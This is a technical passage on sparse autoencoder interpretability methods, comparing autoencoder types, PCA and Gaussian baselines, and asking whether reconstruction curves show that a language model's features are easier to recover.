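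In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. The two are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues separated their effects by training TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, with $k$ = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents. Every surface sat in a 128-dimensional space, but their intrinsic dimensions ranged from 4 to 16. Among surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, that dimension was the main predictor of how quickly error fell with dictionary size, while curvature was the main predictor of the error left at 4,096 latents. The autoencoders reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost perfectly, as expected, since 32 active latents are more than enough to cover 16 flat dimensions.

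All 150 surfaces had the same nominal dimension, so matching widths doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Matching dictionary size at a single value doesn't guarantee one either. Suppose two models have the same error at 16,000 latents, but A's error is proportional to dictionary size to the power −0.1 and B's to the power −0.2. At 64,000 latents, A's error is 87% of its earlier value and B's is 76%, so B is now clearly better. Zaher and colleagues fitted the two Gemma models separately, so their results don't show whether geometry also explains differences between models.

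### PCA as a baseline

One way to account for effective dimension is to compare each autoencoder with a simpler method applied to the same activations. Delisle and Tan used principal component analysis (PCA). Their fixed version reconstructs every activation from the same 64 components, those that follow PC1. Their adaptive version chooses, for each activation, the 64 components other than PC1 with the largest squared coefficients. The table gives content FVU for four Pythia models, and its last column is the autoencoder's error divided by that of adaptive PCA.

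| Model | Nominal dimension | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Autoencoder, $k$ = 64 | Autoencoder relative to adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.44 |

Pythia-70M has the lowest raw reconstruction error of the four models, and Pythia-6.9B has the highest. But Pythia-70M benefits least from a learned dictionary relative to adaptive PCA. Its raw error is probably low in large part because 64 directions can more easily cover a small space. The difference between the two largest models is too small to rank them, because the autoencoder results come from a single random start.

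Comparing an autoencoder with PCA doesn't correct for the harm that outliers do to the autoencoder. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the relative error was 0.67 for the standard autoencoder and 0.45 with the PC1 bypass. Adaptive PCA also has only as many directions as the activation has dimensions, all at right angles, while these autoencoders have four times as many directions. A larger dictionary can lower error even on data with no sparse structure, so some of the autoencoder's advantage may come from dictionary size alone.

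### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A stricter test would train the same kind of autoencoder on artificial data. For each model, a researcher would estimate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations and draw Gaussian samples

$$x' = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2}\varepsilon$$

where every entry of $\varepsilon$ is an independent standard normal value. The samples have the same principal components, participation ratio and fixed-PCA score as the real activations. The researcher would then train autoencoders on both datasets, with the same dictionary size, L0 values and number of training steps, and divide the FVU on real activations by the FVU on Gaussian ones.

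This doesn't seem to be an established way to compare differently trained models, but related experiments suggest it could work. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise at $k$ = 32 and found that doubling the dictionary lowered error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 Small's activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a control that replaces a trained model's token embeddings with Gaussian noise. Explained variance was often far lower than with real text, but the paper didn't match the covariance of the resulting activations to that of the originals, so effective dimension may explain some of the difference.

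The baseline in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the real activations but freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values. It tests how much the reconstruction depends on what the autoencoder learned, whereas a baseline of Gaussian data tests how much it depends on structure in the activations beyond their covariance.

Accounting for the Gaussian baseline can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has variance spread evenly over 400 directions and model B over 200, and their autoencoders reach FVEs of 80% and 86% at an L0 of 50. If the Gaussian autoencoders reach the 50% and 72% calculated earlier, A's autoencoder leaves 20% of the variance unexplained where its baseline leaves 50%, a ratio of 0.40. B's leaves 14% where its baseline leaves 28%, a ratio of 0.50. B has the higher FVE, but A's lower ratio indicates more structure that a sparse dictionary can exploit.

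Such a gain is better evidence of sparse structure than raw FVE. A mean and a covariance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so if both autoencoders are equally well trained, the gain must come from something the covariance doesn't capture. One example is a feature that is strongly active on 1% of tokens and absent from the rest, which gives the activations a long tail along its direction.

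But structure other than separate features could also produce a gain over the Gaussian baseline. An autoencoder can beat the baseline by covering a curved surface with many latents, each for a small patch. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) argues that such surfaces can, in one regime, lead an autoencoder to learn far fewer features than it has latents. Repeated tokens also form clusters that a dictionary can memorize, even in a randomly initialized network.

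Unequal token norms could also produce a gain. Suppose half the tokens have activations three times as long as the others, with directions spread evenly over 400 dimensions. BatchTopK can assign nearly all its active latents to the long activations and explain about 65% of the variance at a mean L0 of 50, compared with 50% for Gaussian data with the same covariance. Giving each Gaussian sample the length of a randomly chosen real activation would remove this advantage.

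The lack of a gain doesn't prove that structure is absent either. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) trained non-sparse autoencoders with only 2 to 6 hidden units on CIFAR-10 images. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the same learning dynamics, even though photographs are far from Gaussian.

The baseline can also hide a real simplification. If a training method removed half of a model's features and this halved the model's effective dimension, the Gaussian autoencoder would improve too, and the ratio might not change. An analyst who only wants fewer latents to read should therefore look at raw FVE at a matched L0.

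## Does the choice of sparse autoencoder change which model looks better?

It can, because each type of autoencoder reconstructs some kinds of activation better than others. If a training method changes a property of the activations that one type handles badly, that type's sparsity–reconstruction curve will differ between the models even when an ideal dictionary would do equally well on both.

The five common types all start by computing an input for each latent,

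$$a_i = w_i\cdot(x-b)$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $b$ is a learned offset. They differ in how they turn these inputs into the activations $z_i$, which involves selecting the active latents and setting their sizes.

### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

A ReLU autoencoder adds a learned bias to each input and sets negative results to zero:

$$z_i = \max(a_i + b_i,\ 0)$$

When the dictionary directions are at right angles, an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ removes every feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ and reduces every remaining activation by $\lambda/2$, as in the earlier example with strengths 5, 2 and 1. This reduction, called shrinkage, adds error without making the code any sparser.

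Shrinkage harms reconstruction most when a model's weaker features are almost as strong as its main ones. Suppose every token in model M has 20 features of strength 10 and 100 of strength 2, while every token in model N has 20 of strength 10 and 10 of strength 6. All features are at right angles, and the dictionary contains all of them. The best code with an L0 of 20 keeps the strong features and drops the weak ones. It leaves 400 of 2,400 units of squared length unexplained in M (16.7%) and 360 of 2,360 in N (15.3%), so N is slightly easier to reconstruct.

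An L1 penalty has to subtract at least 2 from every activation in M, and at least 6 in N, to reach an L0 of 20. This shrinkage adds 20 × 2² = 80 units of error in M and 20 × 6² = 720 in N. The unexplained share becomes 20% in M and 46% in N, so M now looks much easier to reconstruct. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty therefore favours models with a wide gap between strong and weak features.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by keeping the dictionary and the selection of active latents fixed and recalculating the activations to minimize the error. The recalculated activations were larger on average in ReLU autoencoders, as expected from shrinkage, but not in TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. Recalculation reduced the error of both types but closed only part of the gap between them.

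### Separating selection from size

In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed shrinkage by giving the encoder separate parameters for selecting latents and for setting their sizes:

$$z_i = \begin{cases}\max(e^{r_i}a_i + m_i,\ 0) & \text{if } a_i + c_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

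The condition on the right is the gate, which determines whether the latent is active. The learned values $r_i$ and $m_i$ affect only the size of its activation. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of $a_i + c_i$, so it doesn't push $r_i$ and $m_i$ towards values that shrink the activation.

If the penalty were the only loss on the gate, the gate would stay shut. The training loss therefore includes the error of a second reconstruction, built directly from the positive gate values. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary. In the example of M and N, a gated autoencoder could restore the strong features to their full strength, leaving 16.7% unexplained for M and 15.3% for N.

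Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They measured fidelity by how well the subject model predicts text with the reconstruction in place. At many of the places they tested, the gated autoencoders needed only half as many active latents (L0) for comparable fidelity, although the ReLU dictionaries were 50% larger to equalize training compute. The choice of autoencoder can therefore shift a curve by a factor of two in L0, which may be more than the difference between subject models trained with two different methods.

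They also tested whether shrinkage alone explains the gap. On the one-layer model, they froze a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for the size of each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. The L1 penalty had evidently also made the encoder and decoder directions worse, so correcting the activations afterwards doesn't make an L1 comparison reliable.

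### A fixed budget for every token

The TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 design, follows the rule

$$z_i = \begin{cases}a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest for this token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With 32,768 latents, TopK had a better sparsity–reconstruction curve than ReLU and about the same curve as gated autoencoders. But Gao and colleagues note that using exactly $k$ latents on every token is probably not ideal, and that constraining the average would be better.

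This limitation matters when two subject models differ in how evenly their features are spread over tokens. Suppose that every token in model A has 20 active features, while in model B half the tokens have 5 and half have 35, so the average is also 20. All features have the same strength and are at right angles to each other. A TopK autoencoder with $k$ = 20 can reconstruct A perfectly. In B, it can reconstruct the tokens with 5 features but misses 15 features on each token with 35. It therefore misses 15 of every 40 active features, which account for 37.5% of B's total squared length.

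An autoencoder that could use 5 latents on some tokens and 35 on others would reconstruct both models' activations perfectly at an average L0 of 20, so the gap between A and B comes entirely from the autoencoder. The choice of autoencoder could even reverse a real difference. If 10% of the squared length of A's activations were noise that no sparse code could capture, B would be easier to reconstruct when the number of latents could vary (100% explained, compared with 90% for A), but A would still score higher with TopK (90%, compared with 62.5% for B).

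The gap also depends on whether the plot uses $k$ or measured L0. On B's sparser tokens, 15 of the 20 selected latents have nothing to reconstruct. If they all stay at zero, B's measured L0 is 12.5, not 20. A would also lose 37.5% at that L0, so plotting against measured L0 would make the curves coincide. In real activations, though, spare latents can usually fit some weak activity or noise, so they count towards L0 while explaining very little. In Delisle and Tan's TopK autoencoders with $k$ = 64, the measured L0 was between 63.7 and 64.0 for all eight models in one comparison.

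### A budget shared over a batch

BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced in 2024, does not fix the number of latents per token. For a batch of $B$ tokens, it keeps the $kB$ largest inputs across all the tokens. With an average of 20 latents per token, it can give 5 to one token and 35 to another, so it reconstructs both A and B perfectly.

During training, whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this dependence when the trained autoencoder is in use, a fixed cut-off $\tau$ replaces the competition:

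$$z_i = \begin{cases}a_i & \text{if } a_i > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Delisle and Tan estimate $\tau$ by tracking it during training. The L0 on new data can then differ from $k$, so it has to be measured.

BatchTopK favours models whose activity is uneven across tokens. This is an advantage if some tokens have many features, but unequal token norms can also raise the BatchTopK curve, as in the earlier example where half the activations were three times as long as the rest. They would raise the TopK curve less.

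The table gives the share of squared length left unexplained in the four invented models. L0 averages 20 in every row except the TopK row, which uses $k$ = 20. The bottom row includes JumpReLU, described below.

| Autoencoder | A: 20 features on every token | B: 5 or 35 features | M: many faint features | N: a few medium-strength features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 46% |
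| TopK | 0% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Gated, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 15.3% |

ReLU with L1 does well on A and B because neither has weak features to remove, so a tiny penalty is enough. These are the best results each type of autoencoder could achieve with the correct dictionary, and training may not reach them.

### Learned thresholds

JumpReLU autoencoders, introduced later in 2024 by several of the researchers behind gated autoencoders, give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$:

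$$z_i = \begin{cases}a_i + b_i & \text{if } a_i + b_i > \theta_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An activation above the threshold keeps its full size, so there is no built-in shrinkage. The gated autoencoder described above is closely related to JumpReLU. Its gate opens at $a_i = -c_i$, where the size formula gives $m_i - e^{r_i}c_i$, which acts as the threshold. The main difference is that JumpReLU trains its thresholds directly, using an approximate gradient.

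Separate thresholds help when interference affects some features more than others. Suppose one feature has a strength of 10 when present, but overlap with other features gives its latent an input of up to 3 when it is absent. Another feature has a strength of 2 and no interference. A single threshold would have to be above 3 to stop the first latent from firing on interference, but below 2 to detect the second feature. Separate thresholds of 4 and 1 handle both. (BatchTopK could lower the first latent's input with a bias, but its true activations would then be too small.) JumpReLU therefore favours models with uneven interference, as long as training sets the thresholds well.

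Results for GPT-2 suggest that outliers can make this difficult. Delisle and Tan trained some JumpReLU autoencoders with learned thresholds and others with "scheduled" thresholds, which they set from the data and recalibrated periodically. Content FVU was 0.163 at an L0 of 57 with learned thresholds and 0.140 at an L0 of 65 with scheduled ones.

Adding a PC1 bypass to the JumpReLU version with learned thresholds lowered its content FVU by 27%, to 0.120. L0 also rose to 68, but TopK results for GPT-2 at different values of $k$ suggest that this rise explains only 5 to 7 percentage points of the improvement. With TopK, the bypass lowered GPT-2's content FVU by only about 2%. A training method that removed GPT-2's outliers might therefore appear to improve decomposability much more with learned-threshold JumpReLU than with TopK.

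A type of sparse autoencoder with a higher curve is not necessarily better for comparing models. According to Delisle and Tan's summary of SAEBench, improving the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity doesn't reliably improve concept detection, the separation of concepts or automated interpretability scores. In a small blinded study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, human raters found gated and ReLU latents about equally interpretable, despite the large gap between the two types' curves.

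### Rankings that change with the autoencoder

Gorton and Lewis trained both ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty and TopK autoencoders on the robust ResNet18 networks. These networks would be a good test of whether the two types agree on which model looks better, but the published reconstruction curves include only TopK. We therefore don't know whether the L1 autoencoders also reconstructed the robust networks better.

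They probably used the L1 autoencoders to measure L0 on clean and attacked images, because those L0s were as high as 351, which is impossible for a TopK autoencoder with $k$ of 32 or less. Reporting the reconstruction error of the same autoencoders would address one alternative explanation of the TopK result. Each activation comes from one position in the image, and some positions probably contain many more features than others. If adversarial training made the number of features more even across positions, TopK's error would fall even if superposition stayed the same. An L1 penalty lets the number of active features vary by position, so its results would be less sensitive to such a change.

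The ranking of subject models does change in one case from Delisle and Tan's comparison of remedies for outliers, described earlier, although they compared model families rather than training methods. The table shows content FVU for three of the models.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.221 | 0.198 | 0.323 |
| TopK with PC1 bypass | 0.219 | 0.195 | 0.202 |
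| TopK on whitened activations | 0.218 | 0.200 | 0.196 |

Qwen-2.5-7B ranks last with the standard autoencoder, second with the bypass and first with whitening. The other two models' results barely change. Gemma and Qwen differ by only 2% in the bottom row, so Qwen's first place may not mean much. But Qwen's improvement over the standard autoencoder is large, and anyone who used only standard TopK would have concluded that Qwen's content was by far the hardest to decompose.

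Switching between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU might not have revealed the problem, because all three can spend many latents on PC1.

### Stability across random starts

The type of autoencoder also affects whether separate training runs find the same dictionary. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders from different random starts. They ranked each one's latents by importance, measured as the rise in the subject model's loss when they set the latent to zero. They counted a latent as shared if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The table gives the percentage of the 50 most important latents that were shared.

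| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU (scheduled) | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
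| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

With TopK, the most important latents are very unstable in most of the models with strong outliers. With ReLU and L1, they are stable in every model. The reason is that there are many ways to reconstruct PC1. Let $v$ be its direction, and let $d_+$ and $d_-$ be two dictionary directions on opposite sides of $v$, each at an angle $\theta$ to it. Then an activation of length $s$ along $v$ is

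$$s\,v = \frac{s}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

The parts of $d_+$ and $d_-$ that don't point along $v$ cancel out. If the budget has room for both latents, TopK's loss for this pair is the same as for a single latent pointing along $v$, whatever the value of $\theta$. Different random starts therefore end with different sets of latents.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of latents that point along PC1. The pair's activations add up to $s/\cos\theta$, which is $2s$ at an angle of 60°, while the single latent's activation is only $s$.

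Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2. The shared percentage rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and content FVU from 0.1394 to 0.1387. The two versions would be almost the same point on a frontier plot, although the penalized version gives a far more repeatable set of important latents.

Comparing subject models by this kind of stability gives opposite answers with different autoencoders. Of the eight models, GPT-2 scores lowest and Gemma-2-9B highest with TopK, and the two swap places with ReLU and L1. The ReLU scores are all close together, so their order means little on its own, but GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B held the same positions when Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with five random starts for every model.

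The repeat also matched the sparsity of the ReLU autoencoders more closely. Delisle and Tan had tuned the L1 penalties to give an L0 of about 64, but the L0s in the table ranged from 49 to 74. In the repeat, they ranged from 58 to 63.

The gated results are harder to interpret. One gated run on Qwen failed to train properly. For Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty coefficient from 7 to 8 increased the shared percentage from 15% to 77%. Such a small change in one setting shouldn't decide whether a subject model counts as stable.

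### A measured curve is only a lower bound

Measured curves are only lower bounds on the achievable ones, so a gap between two of them doesn't establish which model's achievable curve is higher. If model A reaches an FVE of 0.80 and model B reaches 0.86 at the same L0, the best possible autoencoders could still reach 0.90 for A and 0.87 for B.

The shortfall can be substantial even with a standard recipe. When Delisle and Tan initialized one latent of a GPT-2 autoencoder along PC1, median content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of working latents fell from 2,864 to 2,106. The subject model, dictionary size and $k$ were the same, so the 11% increase in error came only from the initialization.

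In another of their experiments, adding a small penalty on the gated autoencoders' final activations lowered GPT-2's content FVU from 0.157 to 0.147 and L0 from 56.8 to 55.1. Since both the error and the number of active latents fell, the original autoencoders can't have been on the best achievable curve.

The shortfall also differs between subject models. In the comparison of three models above, the bypass lowered content FVU by 0.12 in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 0.003 in the other two. If the bypass counts as an allowed design, the standard autoencoder's shortfall in Qwen was therefore at least 0.12. The true shortfalls could be larger in all three models.

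Training settings can also make some dictionaries fall short by more than others. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a limited compute budget. They also found that the largest learning rate that converges is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so quadrupling the dictionary size halves this limit. A rate that works well in one comparison may therefore work poorly in another with larger dictionaries or longer training.

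Gorton and Lewis trained the autoencoders for all their networks with the same learning rate and batch size. Even after standardization, the robust networks' activations may have been easier to learn from at that rate. If so, part of the gap would come from how quickly the autoencoders trained.

Some shortfalls are visible in the curve itself. The best achievable FVE can't fall when the L0 budget rises, because an autoencoder with a larger budget could leave the extra latents unused. If a measured FVE curve dips as L0 rises, some of its autoencoders must be badly trained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw dips at some places in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B and attributed them to difficulties in training. Their curves plotted a measure based on the subject model's loss, which the autoencoders weren't trained to minimize, so these dips are weaker evidence of a shortfall than dips in FVE would be.

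A smooth curve can still be too low everywhere. The recalculation that Gao and colleagues used to detect shrinkage can measure part of this shortfall, because it finds the best activations for a fixed dictionary and a fixed selection of latents. If it reduced the error by 10% in one subject model and 2% in another, the encoders would not be equally good. The recalculation wouldn't detect a poor selection of latents or a poor dictionary.

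Training several types of autoencoder on each subject model gives a tighter bound, since the best result at each L0 is also achievable. Suppose TopK reaches 0.80 on A and 0.86 on B, but BatchTopK reaches 0.87 on both. The best results are equal, and TopK's gap of 0.06 probably reflects uneven activity in A. If B had been ahead with every type, that would be stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of a real difference. All five types compute the code in a single pass and add up fixed directions, so they could all reconstruct the same model poorly for the same reason.

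## Does a better curve mean that the model's features are easier to recover?

A dictionary recovers a feature if one of its directions points almost exactly along the feature. When researchers know the features, as with synthetic data, they can check this directly, usually by finding the cosine similarity between each feature and the closest dictionary direction. With real models, they have to infer recovery from other evidence. A better curve would be weak evidence of better recovery even if both measured curves were the best achievable, because reconstruction also depends on how many features are active, how often they occur together and how the variance is spread.

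### The argument from superposition

Gorton and Lewis argue that a better curve indicates less superposition, which would make features easier to separate. They expect superposition to raise an autoencoder's loss, partly because more features are active at once, and they knew of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower it. They add that predicting a surprising result should count in favor of their hypothesis, even if someone later finds another explanation.

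That credit seems fair, but at least two other changes could have produced the result. The first is a lower effective dimension. In the earlier example, squeezing featureless Gaussian activations from 400 directions into 200 raised FVE from 50% to 72%, and Elimadi found that adversarial training concentrated the variance of a language model's activations in fewer directions. Standardizing the activations, as Gorton and Lewis did, removes differences in overall scale but doesn't make effective dimensions equal. The second possibility is a change in outliers, since a larger PC1 share lowers total FVU even when content FVU stays the same. Calculating content FVU and a Gaussian baseline for the same networks would test both explanations.

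Superposition and the number of active features are also less closely linked than they would need to be for the argument to hold. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, which have 100 features and 20 hidden units, superposition increases as features become rarer. When every feature is always active, the network has no superposition and stores about 20 features, so perfect reconstruction takes about 20 latents per input. Suppose that when each feature is active 10% of the time, the network stores 40. On average, only 4 of these are active, so an ideal dictionary needs about 4 latents per input. The network with more superposition can then be reconstructed with fewer latents.

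This objection is weaker for ResNet18, because all the networks processed the same kind of images, and adversarial training didn't change how often a given object or texture appeared. But adversarial training may have changed which features the networks kept, and therefore how many were active at once.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, interpret the curve in the opposite way, treating accurate reconstruction from a sparse code as a sign of more superposition. To test this, they generated activations in 256 dimensions from 512 features, with about 5 active at a time, and compared them with Gaussian data of the same mean and variance. At the same explained variance, the codes for the activations generated from features were much sparser than those for the Gaussian data.

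Both groups could be right, because they are comparing different things. Gaussian activity has no sparse features, so it is hard to reconstruct from a few latents. Activations built from a few rare features are much easier to reconstruct, even if the features overlap, but adding more features makes reconstruction harder again. A better curve after training could therefore mean that training reduced superposition, or that it replaced dense activity with sparse features in superposition.

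A curve can improve without any learning. When Heap and colleagues passed both datasets through a small network with random weights, the gap between their curves nearly disappeared. They repeated the test with word vectors and matching Gaussian data, and the random network improved both curves. Random weights stretch some directions more than others, so lower effective dimension may explain part of the improvement.

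### When the correct dictionary scores worse

A dictionary that contains every feature may have a worse curve than one that mixes features together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with the synthetic data described earlier, in which about 11 of 50 features are active on average. The features are at right angles in a 100-dimensional space, so there is no superposition, but some tend to occur together. The researchers knew the features, so they could build the correct autoencoder by hand and compare it with trained ones that also had 50 latents.

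At low L0, the trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations much better than the correct one did, although they had learned the wrong directions. At an L0 of 1, each trained latent mixed many features and matched none of them.

A smaller example shows why mixing helps. Suppose models A and B each have two features at right angles, and each feature has a strength of 1 when active. Each model's dictionary has two latents but can use only one per token. Of the tokens where at least one feature is active, both are active on 10% in model A and 80% in model B. Each feature occurs alone on half of the remaining tokens.

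| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of active features | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Squared length unexplained by the correct dictionary | 9% | 44% |
| Squared length unexplained by the best dictionary | 7% | 3% |
| Largest angle between a latent and its nearest feature | 12° | 43° |

In B, the best dictionary has one latent along the first feature and another almost halfway between the two features. The mixed latent reconstructs the input almost perfectly when both features are active, which is the common case, and does badly only when the second feature occurs alone. In A, mixing is rarely useful, so each latent stays close to one feature.

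At an L0 of 1, B therefore scores better, with 97% explained to A's 93%, but only A's dictionary recovers both features. If the dictionary can use two latents per token, the correct directions reconstruct both models perfectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the mean number of active features the true L0. If two models have different true L0s, training their autoencoders at the same L0 may give one autoencoder a much better chance of recovering its model's features. For example, if the true L0 is 20 in one model and 50 in another, training both autoencoders at 20 suits the first model but encourages the second model's autoencoder to mix features. Mixing raises the second model's curve, perhaps by enough to make that model look easier to decompose. Setting L0 too high can also prevent recovery. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a synthetic experiment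 with 128 features in which TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of them at $k$ = 20 but only 23.4% at $k$ = 50.

How much this matters in real models is unclear. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the dictionary had exactly one latent for each feature, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. The true L0 is also unknown, and the only reliable way they had found to estimate it was to train autoencoders at many L0 values. The synthetic results still show that better reconstruction at a fixed L0 does not always mean better recovery.

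### The right L0 doesn't guarantee recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a harder synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct target L0 (20).

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The paper suggests that TopK allows fewer alternative solutions because it fixes the number of active latents per input. This result doesn't make TopK the best choice for real activations, where the number of active features probably varies between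 tokens.

It is possible to get close to an explained variance of 67% without any knowledge of the features. For Gaussian activations spread evenly over 100 directions, the formula given earlier for the largest components of each activation predicts 65% at an L0 of 20. A Gaussian baseline would have shown that the score of 67% was poor evidence of recovery.

In a second version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

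Rare features had so little effect on the score because the rarest half of the features account for only about 0.7% of all feature activity in this test. A dictionary could miss all of them and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. A training method that made a subject model drop its rare features would have a similarly small effect on the score. An analyst could therefore learn very little from the frontier about whether a dictionary contains a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a model is deceiving someone.

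### Trained and random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether standard measures distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders with $k$ = 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activation has entries. For each model, they compared the following versions:

- the trained model
- the model before training
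- a model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- a model randomized in the same way, except that it kept the trained token embeddings
- the trained model with new random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred

Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained model and the randomized ones, but often far lower for the version with noise as its input. The models randomized after training were closer to the trained model than the model at its original initialization was. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the models randomized after training kept the scale of the trained weights.

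Dictionaries usually reconstruct worst on the trained model with noisy inputs, but they reconstruct well on the randomized models, which have consistent inputs. Consistent token vectors, which let a dictionary reserve latents for common tokens, therefore seem to affect the score more than learned weights do.

To see whether the latents differed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the examples that activated the latent most strongly, calculated the share of its activity on each token, and computed the entropy of those shares. The entropy is zero if the latent is active on only one token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens.

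Entropy increased with depth in trained models, but in randomized models it was generally lower and didn't increase in the same way. For example, one latent in layer 24 of a randomized Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "tasks", while one in layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, since the version with noisy inputs also had high entropy. But only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and were also easy to describe.

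In one sense, the autoencoders did recover features of the random networks. Token identity is a real property of the input, and random weights preserve it well enough for a dictionary to find. This weakens the case for treating a high curve as evidence that training created those features. The entropy results suggest that autoencoders do find something more in trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

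Karvonen and colleagues followed up with more demanding tests on layer 10 of Pythia-1B. They trained TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on the model before and after its training, using 100 million tokens for each.

Two of their measures clearly favoured the trained model. The first, sparse probing, tests how well a classifier can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from one or a few latents. For the second, spurious correlation removal, they train a classifier on biographies in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. They then set the latents most closely related to gender to zero and check whether the classifier identifies professions better in a balanced set. If gender and profession have separate latents, removing the gender latents should help.

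Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. The untrained model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which sets the latents for one class to zero and measures whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the untrained model's higher score, because they designed these measures to compare autoencoders on one model, and the classifiers' initial accuracy differs between models.

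The same caution applies to sparse probing. Classifiers given the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, so a simple classifier could get more information from the trained model's activations. Suppose a single latent gives 80% accuracy on the trained model and 75% on the untrained one, where chance is 50%. The trained model's latent scores higher, but it captures 30 of the 44 available points above chance (68%), while the untrained model's captures 25 of 34 (74%). By that measure, the untrained model's dictionary isolates a larger share of the available information. A comparison of two training methods should report both the single-latent and the full-activation accuracy.

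### Random dictionaries on a trained model

The random-network experiments change the subject model and let the autoencoder learn freely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also reports the reverse experiment, in which the subject model is trained but part of the autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values. The results below are for JumpReLU autoencoders at an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

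| What training could change | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 85% |
| Everything, but decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points | 79% |
| Everything except the encoder directions | 60% |
| Everything except the decoder directions | 58% |

In the second row, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, which allows it to turn by up to 37°. A direction that turns this far can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a target that was originally at right angles to it, so the baseline has considerable room to learn and is less random than it may seem.

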